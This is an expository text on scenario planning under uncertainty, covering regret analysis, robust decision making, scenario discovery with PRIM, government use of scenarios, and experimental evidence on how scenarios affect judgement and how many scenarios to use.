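Even then, the fourth scenario, open models, could matter for a different decision. Once the government has chosen to build capacity, it must decide what the new engineers will do. In one design, they inspect AI companies, which gives the scores in the table. In another, they spend part of their time helping hospitals and banks defend themselves against misuse of downloaded models. Suppose this second design scores 6 instead of 7 if progress stalls, 7 instead of 5 in the open-models scenario, and the same as the first design in the other two. The inspection design is never worse across the first three scenarios.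 With the fourth included, the inspection design's worst regret is 2, against 1 for the second design, so the government should switch to the second.

A table like this can also narrow an argument about probabilities. If the officials treat the other three scenarios as equally likely, waiting has the best average score when the chance of acceleration is below one in six. Building capacity is best between one in six and one in two, and licensing is best above that. An official who puts the chance at 20% and another who puts it at 45% can therefore both support building capacity.

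A weakness of regret is that it depends on the list of options. If the officials took licensing off the list, the worst regret of waiting would fall from 8 to 5, even though waiting would be no better a policy.

Some planners would also call the test too narrow, because a scenario can change how managers understand their business, as Wack wanted, without altering a table they have already filled in. The definition allows for this, since a scenario that leads someone to think of a better option, or to score an old one differently, has changed the decision. But deleting rows doesn't reveal that effect, so planners should run the deletion test after people have had time to argue about the scenarios and propose new options.

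### Stress tests and robust decision making

The scores in such a table should come from stress-testing each option, year by year, in every scenario. The reason an option fails is often more useful than its score. When the sisters test the ten-year lease against the insurer's departure, they find they could survive losing the lunch sales if they could stop paying for the second shop, so they ask for a break clause.

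Planners can also start from the plan. In assumption-based planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War, they list the assumptions that, if wrong, would make the plan fail, then ask which of these could prove false while the plan is still running. The sisters' assumption that the office block will stay full meets both criteria.

A small set of scenarios covers only some combinations of conditions, and a plan may fail under one that no scenario includes. Robust decision making addresses this by running a computer model many times under different assumptions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. A robust option does well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best option in any of them.

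In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, RAND's staff argued about the use of unreliable models. Sceptics challenged their colleagues who built combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, and the sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the predictions. One reply is that a model too uncertain to predict the outcome can still help planners find which assumptions a plan depends on. This is only true if the model includes the things that could make the plan fail.

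The work usually goes in five steps, which the sisters could follow with a spreadsheet.

1. Agree on the goals, the options, the uncertain factors, and how these affect one another. The sisters want to avoid running out of cash within ten years. They are unsure how many of the insurer's desks will be in use and how fast weekend trade will grow.
2. Run each option through the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of values for the uncertain factors.
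3. Mark the runs in which an option fails, and look for conditions that those runs share.
4. Compare the options, including how much each gives up in the futures that suit another one better.
5. Redesign the options where they are weak, and run the model again.

People must agree on the probabilities before they can use methods that calculate a single best option. With robust decision making, they can look at the results before they discuss how likely anything is. If the lease with a break clause survives nearly all the runs in which the insurer leaves, the sisters don't have to agree on how likely the insurer is to leave.

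### Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

A list of several hundred failed runs is of little use. In 2010 Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published scenario discovery, a method for the third step. It searches for simple ranges of the model's inputs that contain most of the failures. Each set of ranges is called a "box". The sisters' box might be "fewer than 40% of the desks are in use, and weekend trade grows by less than 2% a year". Planners can then write a story about a future inside the box.

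Planners judge a box by three measures:

- coverage = failed runs inside the box ÷ all failed runs
- density = failed runs inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box
- interpretability, which has no agreed formula. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, goes by the number of inputs that the box limits, and treats fewer as easier to understand.

A box with low coverage misses many of the failures, and one with low density includes many runs in which the policy didn't fail. The number of inputs is a rough measure of how easy a box is to understand, because one obscure input can be harder to grasp than three familiar ones. The teaching notes *Scenario discovery* call interpretability "highly subjective".

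The usual search method is the patient rule induction method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every run. At each step, it tries cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each input's range, then makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. It repeats this until few runs remain. As the box shrinks, density tends to rise and coverage falls. PRIM keeps the box from every step, and the planner chooses one.

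Bryant and Lempert's example concerned a proposal to increase renewable energy use in the United States. Their data contain 882 runs with nine uncertain inputs. The runs of interest are the 89 in which the policy was very expensive. Anyone can repeat the search with *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a worked example for the free software package EMA Workbench. The run counts in the table are calculated from the shares published in that example.

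| Box | Inputs limited | Runs inside | Runs of interest inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0 | 882 | 89 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| First box | 6 | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Simpler box | 4 | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Simplest box | 3 | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The policy was expensive in all 45 runs inside the first box, so the box's density is 45 ÷ 45 = 1.0. Its coverage is 45 ÷ 89, or 0.51, which means it misses almost half of the expensive runs. The box also limits six inputs, and a story with six conditions is hard to remember.

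The simplest box has a lower density, because the policy was not very expensive in 27 of the runs inside it, or 28%. A planner who told a minister "in these conditions the policy will be too expensive" would be wrong in more than a quarter of those runs. But the box contains 23 more of the expensive runs than the first one, and the planner can describe it in a sentence: the policy is expensive when biomass is scarce, the fallback supply costs a lot, and consumers hardly cut their demand as prices rise. Another 21 expensive runs lie outside the box, and a search for a second box to hold them found none that met the required standard. Almost a quarter of the expensive runs therefore have no simple description.

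The right balance between coverage and density depends on the consequences of missing a failure and of raising a false alarm. In *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, Doss-Gollin (2026) gives students three boxes, or sets of conditions, for predicting when a plan to protect a house from floods by raising it one metre would fail. One box requires only that the sea rise by more than 0.4 metres a century. It contains 94% of the failures (its coverage), but only 31% of the cases in it are failures (its density). A narrower box requires a much faster rise and more frequent storms, and has a coverage of 34% and a density of 96%. If a failure would drown people, it seems better to use the first box and accept about two false alarms for every real failure. The narrower box suits an owner who has to justify an expensive extra measure and wants to be nearly certain that it is needed.

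Planners should also check that a box did not arise by chance. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods, lists two checks. One repeats the search on random resamples of the runs, and the other estimates the probability that the program limited an input by chance. In the renewable energy example, the three inputs of the simplest box appeared in all ten resamples. The fourth input, the cost of making fuel from plant fibre, appeared in nine, but the second check gave a probability of about 16% that its limit was due to chance, and EMA Workbench dropped it. Arzamasov found that PRIM's boxes are largely random when there are few runs. He trained a statistical model on the real runs and used it to label many more, which cut the number of real runs needed by 75% on average.

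The choice of search method seems to matter less than these checks. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* found that a newer, more elaborate method did no better than PRIM or CART, an established alternative.

Two choices that planners make before the search have more influence on the result. They decide what counts as a failure, and Doss-Gollin has students change that definition to see how different inputs become important. They also set the range for each input. Under deep uncertainty they usually sample those ranges evenly, so although the renewable energy policy was very expensive in 10% of runs, this does not mean that it had a 10% chance of being very expensive. Allowing higher prices for the fallback supply would probably have changed the percentage.

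Bryant and Lempert's method produces one scenario for one kind of failure, not a set of alternatives. Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, criticise the reliance on a single result, since real decisions involve several conflicting goals. They group simulation runs by how several results develop over time, then look for the input ranges behind each group. They demonstrate this on a fictional protest movement and assume that everyone involved accepts their model of it. That is a large assumption, because the parties to a real dispute may disagree about the model itself.

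The US government's 2012 planning study of the Colorado River used the method to describe the conditions under which the water system would fail, in terms of the river's average flow and its worst run of dry years. Researchers have also tested whether water managers understand such scenarios.

### Sets built around a policy and sets that leave it out

Scenario discovery starts from a policy and searches for futures in which it fails. Most published scenario sets start from the outside world instead, and readers have to work out the policy implications themselves. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and de Wit, 2019), a guide from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, calls this second kind contextual scenarios.

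When a scenario set is built around a policy's weak points, every scenario bears on the decision. Such sets may also make governments easier to hold to account. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review for the European Environment Agency, mentions Lempert's suggestion that auditors and the public could use scenario discovery to judge whether officials had tested their plans properly.

But a scenario set built around one policy can miss the weaknesses of the others. In the AI example, waiting goes badly wrong only if progress accelerates. Officials looking for the weak points of waiting would write that scenario and might stop there. They would then choose strict licensing without having seen how badly it does if progress stalls. They would also have to start again whenever the government changed its policy. One remedy is to search for the weak points of every option, including any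 that no one involved supports.

Scenario sets that come from a model have a further gap, because a model cannot produce an event that its builders left out. The European Environment Agency review cites a comparison of 22 scenario studies. Half of them included surprises or sharp breaks, but none of the studies that relied on models did.

General sets can include such surprises. Many organisations can share one, and it remains usable when policy changes. Their weakness is that nobody has checked whether they matter to a particular decision. Dammers and colleagues report that policymakers often see scenario studies as "gratuitous intellectual exercises", partly because so many come without guidance on how to use them. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rate government capabilities against AI scenarios. They similarly criticise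 the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 for describing possible worlds rather than what the government must be able to do, but allow that this may be a necessary first step.

Leaving policy out of a scenario set can also remove the factor that matters most. Doss-Gollin describes a 2019 study by Lamontagne and colleagues, who ran a model of the climate and the economy 5.2 million times. They found that warming by 2100 depended mainly on how fast the world increased its efforts to cut emissions, which is a policy choice. A set that varied only physical and economic conditions would have left that factor out.

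Much of the dispute over leaving policy out of scenarios is resolved by separating a government's own policy from the policies of other governments. A government should not treat its own decision as an uncertainty, since it would then be predicting what it is supposed to choose. Its scenarios should include other governments' decisions, which it does not control. For a small country, these include the rest of the world's emissions policy.

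Climate researchers use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five scenarios for world development that leave out new climate policies but differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and adapt to warming. These differences matter to a whole class of policies, so the set is not tied to any one of them. Researchers can add a policy to each pathway and compare the results. A ministry could use a general set of AI scenarios in the same way, and add its own scenario if its policy has a weak point that the general set does not cover.

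### What governments do with scenarios

Even a highly relevant set has no effect if officials ignore the scenarios that would change their minds. The European Environment Agency review covered 52 works on how well scenarios perform, and found little compelling evidence for their commonly claimed benefits. Only one study had measured the link between scenario use and an organisation's performance. That study found that scenario users in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, had higher profits and returns on capital. This is weak evidence that scenarios help, because profitable firms can more easily afford planners. The review found no study that had properly checked afterwards whether scenario users adopted more robust strategies.

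The same year, Axel Volkery, who managed that project for the Agency, and his colleague Teresa Ribeiro concluded that governments used scenarios more to frame issues and start debates than to devise options or test their robustness. The review suggests this is partly because government departments have competing aims, so a scenario team may have no clear client, and partly because short-term concerns often decide the outcome.

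Dammers and colleagues cite a 2008 survey of Dutch government departments and related research institutes in which nearly all respondents knew about scenarios and more than 90% used them. But studies of a major 2006 scenario set found that officials often used only part of it. The housing and planning ministry considered the full range in only a few policy processes. It based important decisions, such as agreements on where to build new housing, on a single scenario or forecast.

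The national plan for the Randstad, the urban region that includes Amsterdam and Rotterdam, considered only two scenarios, both with high economic growth. When the 2008 economic crisis began, officials did not know which planned projects would still be worthwhile in a weaker economy. According to the project leader, the planners saw high growth as a goal as well as a possibility. They assumed that investors' optimism would help to produce it, and that low-growth scenarios would undermine that optimism. The planners still needed low-growth scenarios to choose projects, though their concern about optimism may be a reason to leave such scenarios out of a speech to investors.

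A 2013 study of cost-benefit analyses for motorway extensions found that most presented a single scenario, usually the one with the most traffic growth, as if it were the middle of the range. More traffic makes a new road look more worthwhile, so the omitted low-growth scenarios were the ones most likely to change the decision. Dammers and colleagues report that researchers sometimes come under pressure to choose scenarios that favour a project.

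A high-growth scenario is sometimes the right one to use. Dutch law requires ministries to assume the highest traffic growth when they plan for air quality near roads. The rule protects people's health if traffic grows that fast, though it may lead the government to spend too much if it doesn't. The same scenario can be cautious for planning air quality but optimistic for deciding whether to build the road.

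Officials also misread the scenarios' policy assumptions. The 2006 scenarios were based on the assumption that existing national policy would continue, so that users could measure the effect of a new policy against that baseline. Officials copied the figures into many policy documents without taking this assumption into account. If a scenario already includes the effect of an existing fuel tax, for example, an official who counts that effect again will underestimate traffic.

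Some of the reasons officials gave are harder to dismiss. They have to negotiate with many public bodies, companies and campaign groups, and said these talks need a simple, clear picture of the future. A team could meet that need by negotiating over one scenario, then testing the agreement against the others before anyone signs it.

Shell had a rule to test every significant investment proposal against different scenarios before deciding on it. Dammers and colleagues point out that public bodies often lack the hierarchy to impose such a rule, but a finance ministry that approves spending has some power to do so. Many of the motorway studies calculated results for several scenarios but published them for only one, so the ministry could start by rejecting any analysis that omits results already calculated.

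## Intelligibility and the effect of scenarios on judgement

Dutch officials had a full set of scenarios in 2006 but often planned with only part of it. A set can change a decision only if the decision-makers can keep several futures in mind and tell them apart. Researchers have also tested how reading and writing scenarios affects judgement, and the effects are not always good.

### What users should be able to do

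A scenario set is intelligible if its intended users can retell each scenario without looking at the text, including what causes what, and say how it differs from the others. They must also be able to say, from memory, which scenario a new event fits, or that it fits several equally well.

The sisters could test their scenarios on the cousin who would work in the second shop. They give him the scenarios, wait a week, and ask him to retell them. Then they ask him which scenario a few invented events belong to, such as the insurer cancelling its sandwich order for Friday meetings. If he chooses the one where a chain café opens, because the sisters lose customers there too, he has remembered that business gets worse but forgotten why. Another event could be a hot July, which fits every scenario, and he should be able to say so.

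A simple scenario can fail this test. "Trade gets worse" is easy to remember, but it would fit the cancelled sandwiches, a new competitor or a burst water main. A slightly longer scenario that includes the cause is easier to use.

A vivid scenario can pass the test and still mislead. Suppose one sister writes a page about the insurer's last day, when the security guard buys the final bacon roll and the street is dark by six. A month later the other sister can retell the story, explain how it differs from the other scenarios, and say that a letting agent's board would fit it. But her estimate of the chance that the insurer will leave has risen from one in ten to one in two, although the page contained no new information about the insurer's plans.

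Persuasiveness is a separate quality, because a persuasive scenario changes what people want to do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits a scenario named "Brave New World", about a deregulated global market, with convincing UPS managers to invest in retail locations. The investment may have been good, but a persuasive scenario does not replace a stress test.

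### Names, stories and tables

Planners use several devices to make scenarios easier to grasp, and each leaves something out.

A good name helps people recall a scenario's content. Cardoso and Emes (2014), in *The Use and Value of Scenario Planning*, list the names Shell has used since the 1990s. "Barricades", from 1992, was a world in which national interests dominated, which a reader could almost guess from the name. "Prism", from 2002, was a more regional world of many cultures, which few readers would guess. A name also leaves out the scenario's causes, and it can make the scenario sound good or bad, so a manager who hears "Barricades" may not ask how a company could do well there.

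Shell's "Crisis" scenario is often cited as a case of managers recognising a scenario as it happened. Cardoso and Emes write that Shell's executives saw the 1973 Yom Kippur war as a sign that the crisis was unfolding, and changed their refinery investments and stockpiled oil before the embargo. Part of this account is doubtful, because Arab producers announced cuts in output 11 days after the war began, which is far too little time to change a refinery. Either Shell had begun to prepare earlier, or people have made the story neater in retelling it.

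A narrative gives the order of events and the links between them, which readers need to retell it. It also follows only one path, so readers don't see where events could have gone differently.

A table of end states makes scenarios easy to compare, because every scenario has an entry in the same rows, but it leaves out how and when each scenario reached its end state. If the insurer leaves in the second year in one scenario and in the ninth in another, a table for year ten has the same entry for both, even though the sisters could be bankrupt in the first case and comfortable in the second.

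### What the two-axis grid hides

The grid of two crossed uncertainties combines some of these devices. Someone who remembers the sisters' two questions, whether the insurer stays and whether the council closes the street to cars, can reconstruct the outline of all four scenarios and say how any two differ. This makes the grid easier to recall than a list of four unrelated stories.

The grid is less helpful for placing new events. If the insurer sublets half its floors to a college, or the council closes the street only on Saturdays, the event falls somewhere between the corners. If a chain café opens nearby, the event doesn't fit on the grid.

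It also makes each corner look like a single future, although the sisters' earlier five-factor consistency check left 18 possible combinations, spread unevenly across the grid.

| Corner of the grid | Combinations it contains | Of these, with a chain café |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer stays, street open to cars | 8 | 4 |
| Insurer stays, street closed to cars | 4 | 2 |
| Insurer leaves, street open to cars | 4 | 2 |
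| Insurer leaves, street closed to cars | 2 | 1 |

The corner that most resembles the present contains eight combinations of the other three factors. In two of them footfall is low and a chain café has opened, so the sisters could go out of business even if the insurer stays across the road. If they wrote up only a cheerful version of that corner, the grid would not show this possibility. They could reduce the risk of overlooking it by printing under each corner what they have assumed about the other three factors.

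Planners have little evidence that the grid works better than other methods of building scenarios. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) reviewed 137 articles and found neither theoretical reasons nor data for preferring one method to another.

### Scenarios that come from simulations

Scenario discovery has its own problem with intelligibility. Its standard boxes limit each input separately, and failures don't always fit inside one. Suppose the sisters go broke whenever they sell fewer than 500 lunches a week in total. The box "fewer than 300 on weekdays and fewer than 200 at weekends" contains only failures, but it leaves out a failing week with 350 weekday lunches and 100 weekend ones.

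Analysts can fix this by rotating the inputs, or combining several of them into a new one, before drawing the box. For the sisters, the new input would be total lunches, and a single condition on it would describe every failure. But a weighted combination of lunches and interest rates might fit the data just as well and be meaningless.

In two behavioural experiments reported in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015), users preferred the greater accuracy and simplicity that rotation made possible, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. The usual measure of interpretability, the number of inputs that a box limits, would not capture this difference.

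The researchers also interviewed experts about scenarios from both traditions. The experts found qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought simulation-based scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing between options. A planning team could therefore use both kinds at different stages. But these are users' opinions, and people can prefer a format without making better choices with it.

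### Whether scenarios reduce overconfidence

People who forecast a quantity are usually too sure of themselves. When asked for a range that is 90% likely to contain the true value, they tend to give one that is too narrow. Scenarios might help by reminding them of other ways things could go.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested this idea on MBA students, who widened their ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to offset another, people's tendency to ignore outcomes they haven't pictured. The correction is crude, since nothing ensures that the two errors are the same size.

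Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek got different results from psychology undergraduates. *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (Crawford, 2021) reviews both studies, and the table compares them.

| | Schoemaker | Kuhn and Sniezek |
|---|---|---|
| What students forecast | Issues they chose, such as a profit margin | Set topics, such as Chicago's murder rate |
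| How far ahead | 1 to 5 years | 10 to 50 years |
| Source of the scenarios | Students wrote them in most conditions | Researchers supplied them |
| Time allowed | Usually a week or more | Under an hour |
| Control group without scenarios | No | Yes |
| Ranges after one scenario | Wider | Narrower |
| Ranges after a high and a low scenario | Narrower | Wider |

The two studies disagree about the effects of both a single scenario and a pair, which may be because they set different tasks. Students who spend a week writing about an issue they know will probably discover causes they had overlooked, whereas a student who reads one paragraph about world population in 2040 is given an answer. For pairs, Schoemaker thought that the extreme stories his students wrote were too hard to believe, which made the middle of the range look safer. These explanations are reasonable, but the studies differ in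 too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

Part of the conflict also arises because "confidence" can mean either how sure people say they are or how narrow a range they forecast. Students in Kuhn and Sniezek's study rated themselves as more confident than the control group whether they had read one scenario or several, yet those who read a high and a low scenario also gave wider ranges. People can feel surer of their forecast while allowing for more error in it. A planner who wants to know whether scenarios have reduced overconfidence should therefore ask for ranges and check them against actual outcomes.

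### How experts changed their minds

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) built four scenarios with the two-axis method and used them in one-day workshops at three American transport organisations, with people whose jobs involve planning. The organisations invited company owners, transport executives, government planners and others for their knowledge of the region.

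At an ocean port, the experts judged 15 possible investments, such as roads and rail lines, over a 30-year horizon. They said whether the port should make each one and how sure they were, once before reading anything and again after discussing several scenarios. Their average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty, but 198 of the 285 individual judgements changed.

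Experts' judgements tended to change in line with the scenario they had worked on. Each expert spent the morning in a group that worked on only one scenario, then answered the questions again before hearing about the others. Of the judgements that changed, 63% became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for the whole sample.

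This is good evidence that people understood their scenario well enough to apply it. It also shows the risk of stopping at lunchtime, when an expert who has worked on only one scenario would leave with a recommendation that suits that scenario, and colleagues from another group might leave with the opposite one.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose one of four funding strategies, which ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. They chose specific projects 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time after comparing several scenarios. The second most flexible strategy's share of choices rose from 12% to 23%.

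A shift of 15 percentage points would matter in a real budget, but the scenarios may not have caused all of it. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have had a similar effect without any scenarios. The questionnaire also identified which strategies were more flexible, which may have suggested the answer. And the researchers' statistical test treated 351 recommendations from 27 people as independent, so the result is less certain than the test implies.

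### When scenarios help and when they harm

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the most favourable result. It studied 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, the sisters might sign the lease if an adviser says they will probably keep 60% of their customers, but refuse if the adviser says they will probably lose 40%. Students who had done scenario planning showed less of this bias. They also reported better decisions than students who used traditional planning tools.

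Crawford adds that Meissner and Wulf compared the full process with a shortened one and with no planning. The shortened process may have been no better than no planning at reducing framing bias. If so, the benefit comes from working through the whole exercise, and a minister who reads only the summary shouldn't expect the same benefit. The evidence on decision quality is weaker than the evidence on framing because the students rated their own decisions.

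In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students in Turkey charts of 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast demand for the next week and decided how many of each product to make. One group saw only the charts, a second also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read more strongly worded versions. The researchers had generated every chart by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so they could measure the students' decisions against a known best forecast of 125.

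| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The mild scenarios increased the average error by 44%. That increase is about one standard deviation among participants in the same group, a large effect for a psychology experiment. The scenarios did not make participants less overconfident either. In all three groups, nearly everyone greatly underestimated how much demand could vary. Yet the students who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for both clarity and usefulness.

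The likely reason is that the students believed whichever scenario matched the latest figure. People already read too much into the last point on a chart. For the steadier products, each 10-unit gap between the last week's sales and the average moved the forecast about 11 units further from the truth without scenarios, and about 15 units with them. If sales had just gone up, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain why, and the students appear to have discounted the pessimistic one.

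The experiment's design made this harm easy to produce, because demand did not depend on anything in the scenarios. A student who took a story about a supplier dispute seriously was bound to do worse, whereas in a real company, news of a dispute might improve the forecast. The experiment still shows that presenting a best case and a worst case together won't necessarily produce a balanced judgement.

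The results of Meissner and Wulf and of Goodwin and colleagues are compatible because their tasks differed so much. Meissner and Wulf's students spent a day building scenarios with a facilitator and then took a test of framing, while Goodwin and colleagues' participants read two short paragraphs per product and forecast a single week. Scenarios were never meant to improve a forecast for next week, and planners who use them that way are likely to get poor results.

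Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups, so that neither gets ignored. The port workshop did roughly this, with each group presenting its scenario to the others after lunch. The sisters could each argue from a different scenario before they decide together.

### What the experiments have not tested

None of these experiments measured intelligibility directly. Crawford searched the literature up to May 2018 and found 16 publications that tested the effects of scenarios on thinking. They measured 11 things, including confidence, surprise and believability, but not whether people could retell a scenario or place a new event in it. Ratings of clarity are a poor substitute, since people often think they understand something until they have to explain it.

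In the studies Crawford reviewed, laboratory sessions most often lasted a day or less, whereas studies inside organisations typically ran for about three months. About half of the studies used students, who may be easier to influence. Every study that found no change on some measure included experts, which fits with how rarely the most confident experts at the port changed their minds.

The longer studies inside organisations have different weaknesses. Most asked participants to rate their own thinking or their organisation before and after a workshop, and people who have just spent several days at a workshop have a reason to say that it changed them. One researcher, Thomas Chermack, was also an author of all six quasi-experimental articles.

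Phadnis and colleagues came closest to studying a real decision, because the organisations had promised to consider the experts' views. But the experts were not accountable for their recommendations, and the researchers did not measure what was eventually built. They also tested a single use of scenarios, whereas a company like Shell returns to them for years. We cannot tell from these workshops whether the experts' stronger preference for flexible plans lasted until the next budget.

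## How many scenarios to use

Most handbooks recommend three to five scenarios. With fewer, planners may miss a future that would ruin their plan, and with more, users start to confuse them. Authors give a different reason for each number, and few of those reasons come from experiments.

### The reasons behind each number

In 1985, after leaving Shell, Pierre Wack wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that the ideal number of scenarios was "one plus two", meaning one that shows where current expectations could break down and two that describe different worlds. Like Wilson, he warned against three scenarios that differ only by degree, because many managers treat the middle one as a forecast.

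Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario work at Shell after Wack, went further in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). He advised planners to be wary of any set of three, for the same reason, and to stop at four because beyond that the scenarios blur together. In a 1995 article, Paul Schoemaker described two quick ways to start. Planners can put all the good outcomes into one scenario and all the bad ones into another, or they can cross the two most important uncertainties to get four scenarios. He meant both as first drafts to check and revise.

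Amer, Daim and Jetter collected advice on how many scenarios to use in a 2013 review of scenario planning. The table combines their advice with the reasons that Wack, Schwartz, and Seeve and Vilkkumaa give.

| Number | Reason to use it | Reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy to plan with | Offers no alternative |
| 2 | Strong contrast | Readers see a good future and a bad one |
| 3 | Room for the expected future and two challenges to it | Readers choose the middle one |
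| 4 | Fits two crossed axes and has no middle | The extremes of two axes can polarise thinking |
| 5 | Room for a future that does not fit the axes | More to read and test |
| 6 or more | Wider coverage | High cost, and users confuse the scenarios |

The warning about using three scenarios applies mainly to scenarios that vary along one scale. If the sisters describe a year with fewer lunches, one with the same number and one with more, the second is obviously the middle one. Three is a reasonable number if they instead describe the insurer leaving, a chain café opening and the council closing the street, because none of these is in the middle.

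An even number doesn't prevent people from choosing a favourite either. The 2006 Dutch set had four scenarios, but the housing ministry still based important decisions on only one. In 2015, Dutch research agencies published a new set with just two reference scenarios, High and Low. Having two makes it harder to ignore half the range by accident, but it also encourages readers to see growth as good and its absence as bad.

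### Whether the advice has been tested

This advice is based on what Wack and Schwartz saw managers do, and later authors largely repeated it. The experiments on overconfidence compared using no scenarios, one scenario and two scenarios. None gave randomly chosen groups three, four, five or eight scenarios and compared the results.

Two of the warnings have some experimental support. Participants trained in the cone of plausibility tended to write a baseline, a best case and a worst case. In the experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario made students' forecasts worse. Both results suggest that people readily sort scenarios into good and bad, but neither shows how many scenarios to use.

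The usual argument against large sets is that people can only think about a few things at once. Seeve and Vilkkumaa cite earlier work that found people have difficulty comparing many scenarios that differ in kind. They also mention the brain's limited capacity to handle several concepts at once, but they apply it to people trying to work out how a dozen factors interact. The argument supports keeping sets small, but it doesn't show that the limit is five. A team that meets every month could probably learn more scenarios than a minister who reads a summary once.

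Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give groups different numbers of scenarios from the same collection, then test them as the sisters tested their cousin. They could also check whether each group's plan would work in the scenarios the group never saw, since a small set might be easy to remember and still lead to a fragile plan.

### What one more scenario costs

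An extra scenario has several costs, and they grow at different rates.

Planners often worry most about the work of building scenarios. A full scenario project can take five months or longer, but much of that time goes into interviews, research and agreeing on the question, which the team must do whether it writes three scenarios or six. The team may also overestimate the work. Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinose (2019), in *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested*, surveyed people who had taken the same executive course and then worked on scenario projects. In 128 projects, 62 respondents spent a smaller share of their working time than they had expected, 61 spent the same, and only 5 spent more. People and organisations with more scenario experience tended to need less time.

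These figures come from the respondents' own recollections. Almost half of everyone surveyed had never worked on a scenario project before the course, so they may have begun with inflated expectations. Ramirez and colleagues also found that respondents reported spending less time on projects they considered lower in quality. The study didn't measure how the time varied with the number of scenarios, so it doesn't show how much time a fifth scenario would add.

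The effort of reading a scenario set grows faster than the number of scenarios, because users must be able to tell each new one from all the others. Three scenarios form 3 pairs, four form 6, five form 10, and eight form 28. Users don't have to study every pair, but when two scenarios look alike, they may struggle to decide which one a new event fits.

Testing costs are easier to calculate:

hours = options × scenarios × minutes per rating ÷ 60

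A team that spends 15 minutes rating each of 20 options needs five hours per scenario. Five scenarios take 25 hours, while all 32 combinations of five two-valued factors take 160 hours, or four weeks for one person. Having a second person check every rating doubles the total.

Mengesha and colleagues ran into this limit in 2026 when they set out to rate 65 government capabilities against 28 AI crisis scenarios, a total of 1,820 ratings. At 15 minutes per rating, one person would need 455 hours. The team rated only 13 of the capabilities, with at most two raters for each, and attributed this to a shortage of person-hours rather than to the method.

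The team saved time by having raters first ask whether a capability was relevant to the scenario, and skip the remaining questions if it wasn't. It also tried having language models assign ratings, but wants to check these against expert judgement before relying on them. Planners could save more time by testing in two rounds. In the earlier calculation, they could test all 20 options in five scenarios, then test only the best four in the other 27. The first round would take 25 hours and the second 27, for a total of 52 hours instead of 160. However, the first round might eliminate an option whose strengths appear only in the remaining scenarios.

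Planners often don't budget for updating their scenarios, because the updating happens after the project has ended. Every scenario contains assumptions about the present that go out of date, and a larger set has more assumptions to check. Planners who neglect this may keep using a large set long after the world has changed, partly because replacing it would be so much work.

A larger set also makes it easier for people to find a scenario that supports what they already want. A roads department with eight scenarios is more likely to find one with heavy traffic than a department with three. Using fewer scenarios is a poor remedy, though, because the department might keep only the one with heavy traffic, as happened in many of the Dutch motorway studies.

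### What leaving a future out can cost

Planners can see the staff time that extra scenarios take, but they see the harm from leaving out a future only if that future arrives, so they can easily underestimate it. Mengesha and colleagues cite the UK's focus on influenza before COVID-19 as an example. They also criticise the country's current national security risk assessment for excluding emerging risks beyond a two-year horizon, since such a rule leaves out futures before anyone has considered their consequences.

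Planners can compare the two costs without agreeing on a probability. Suppose the sisters would need a weekend, which they value at £500, to write and test a scenario in which the insurer leaves. If they left it out and signed the lease without a break clause, the insurer's departure could cost them £100,000 in rent on an empty shop. If the scenario would lead them to ask for the clause, it is worth writing when the chance of the insurer leaving is above 500 ÷ 100,000, or 0.5%. One sister puts that chance at 10% and the other at 50%, both far above 0.5%, so they should write it.

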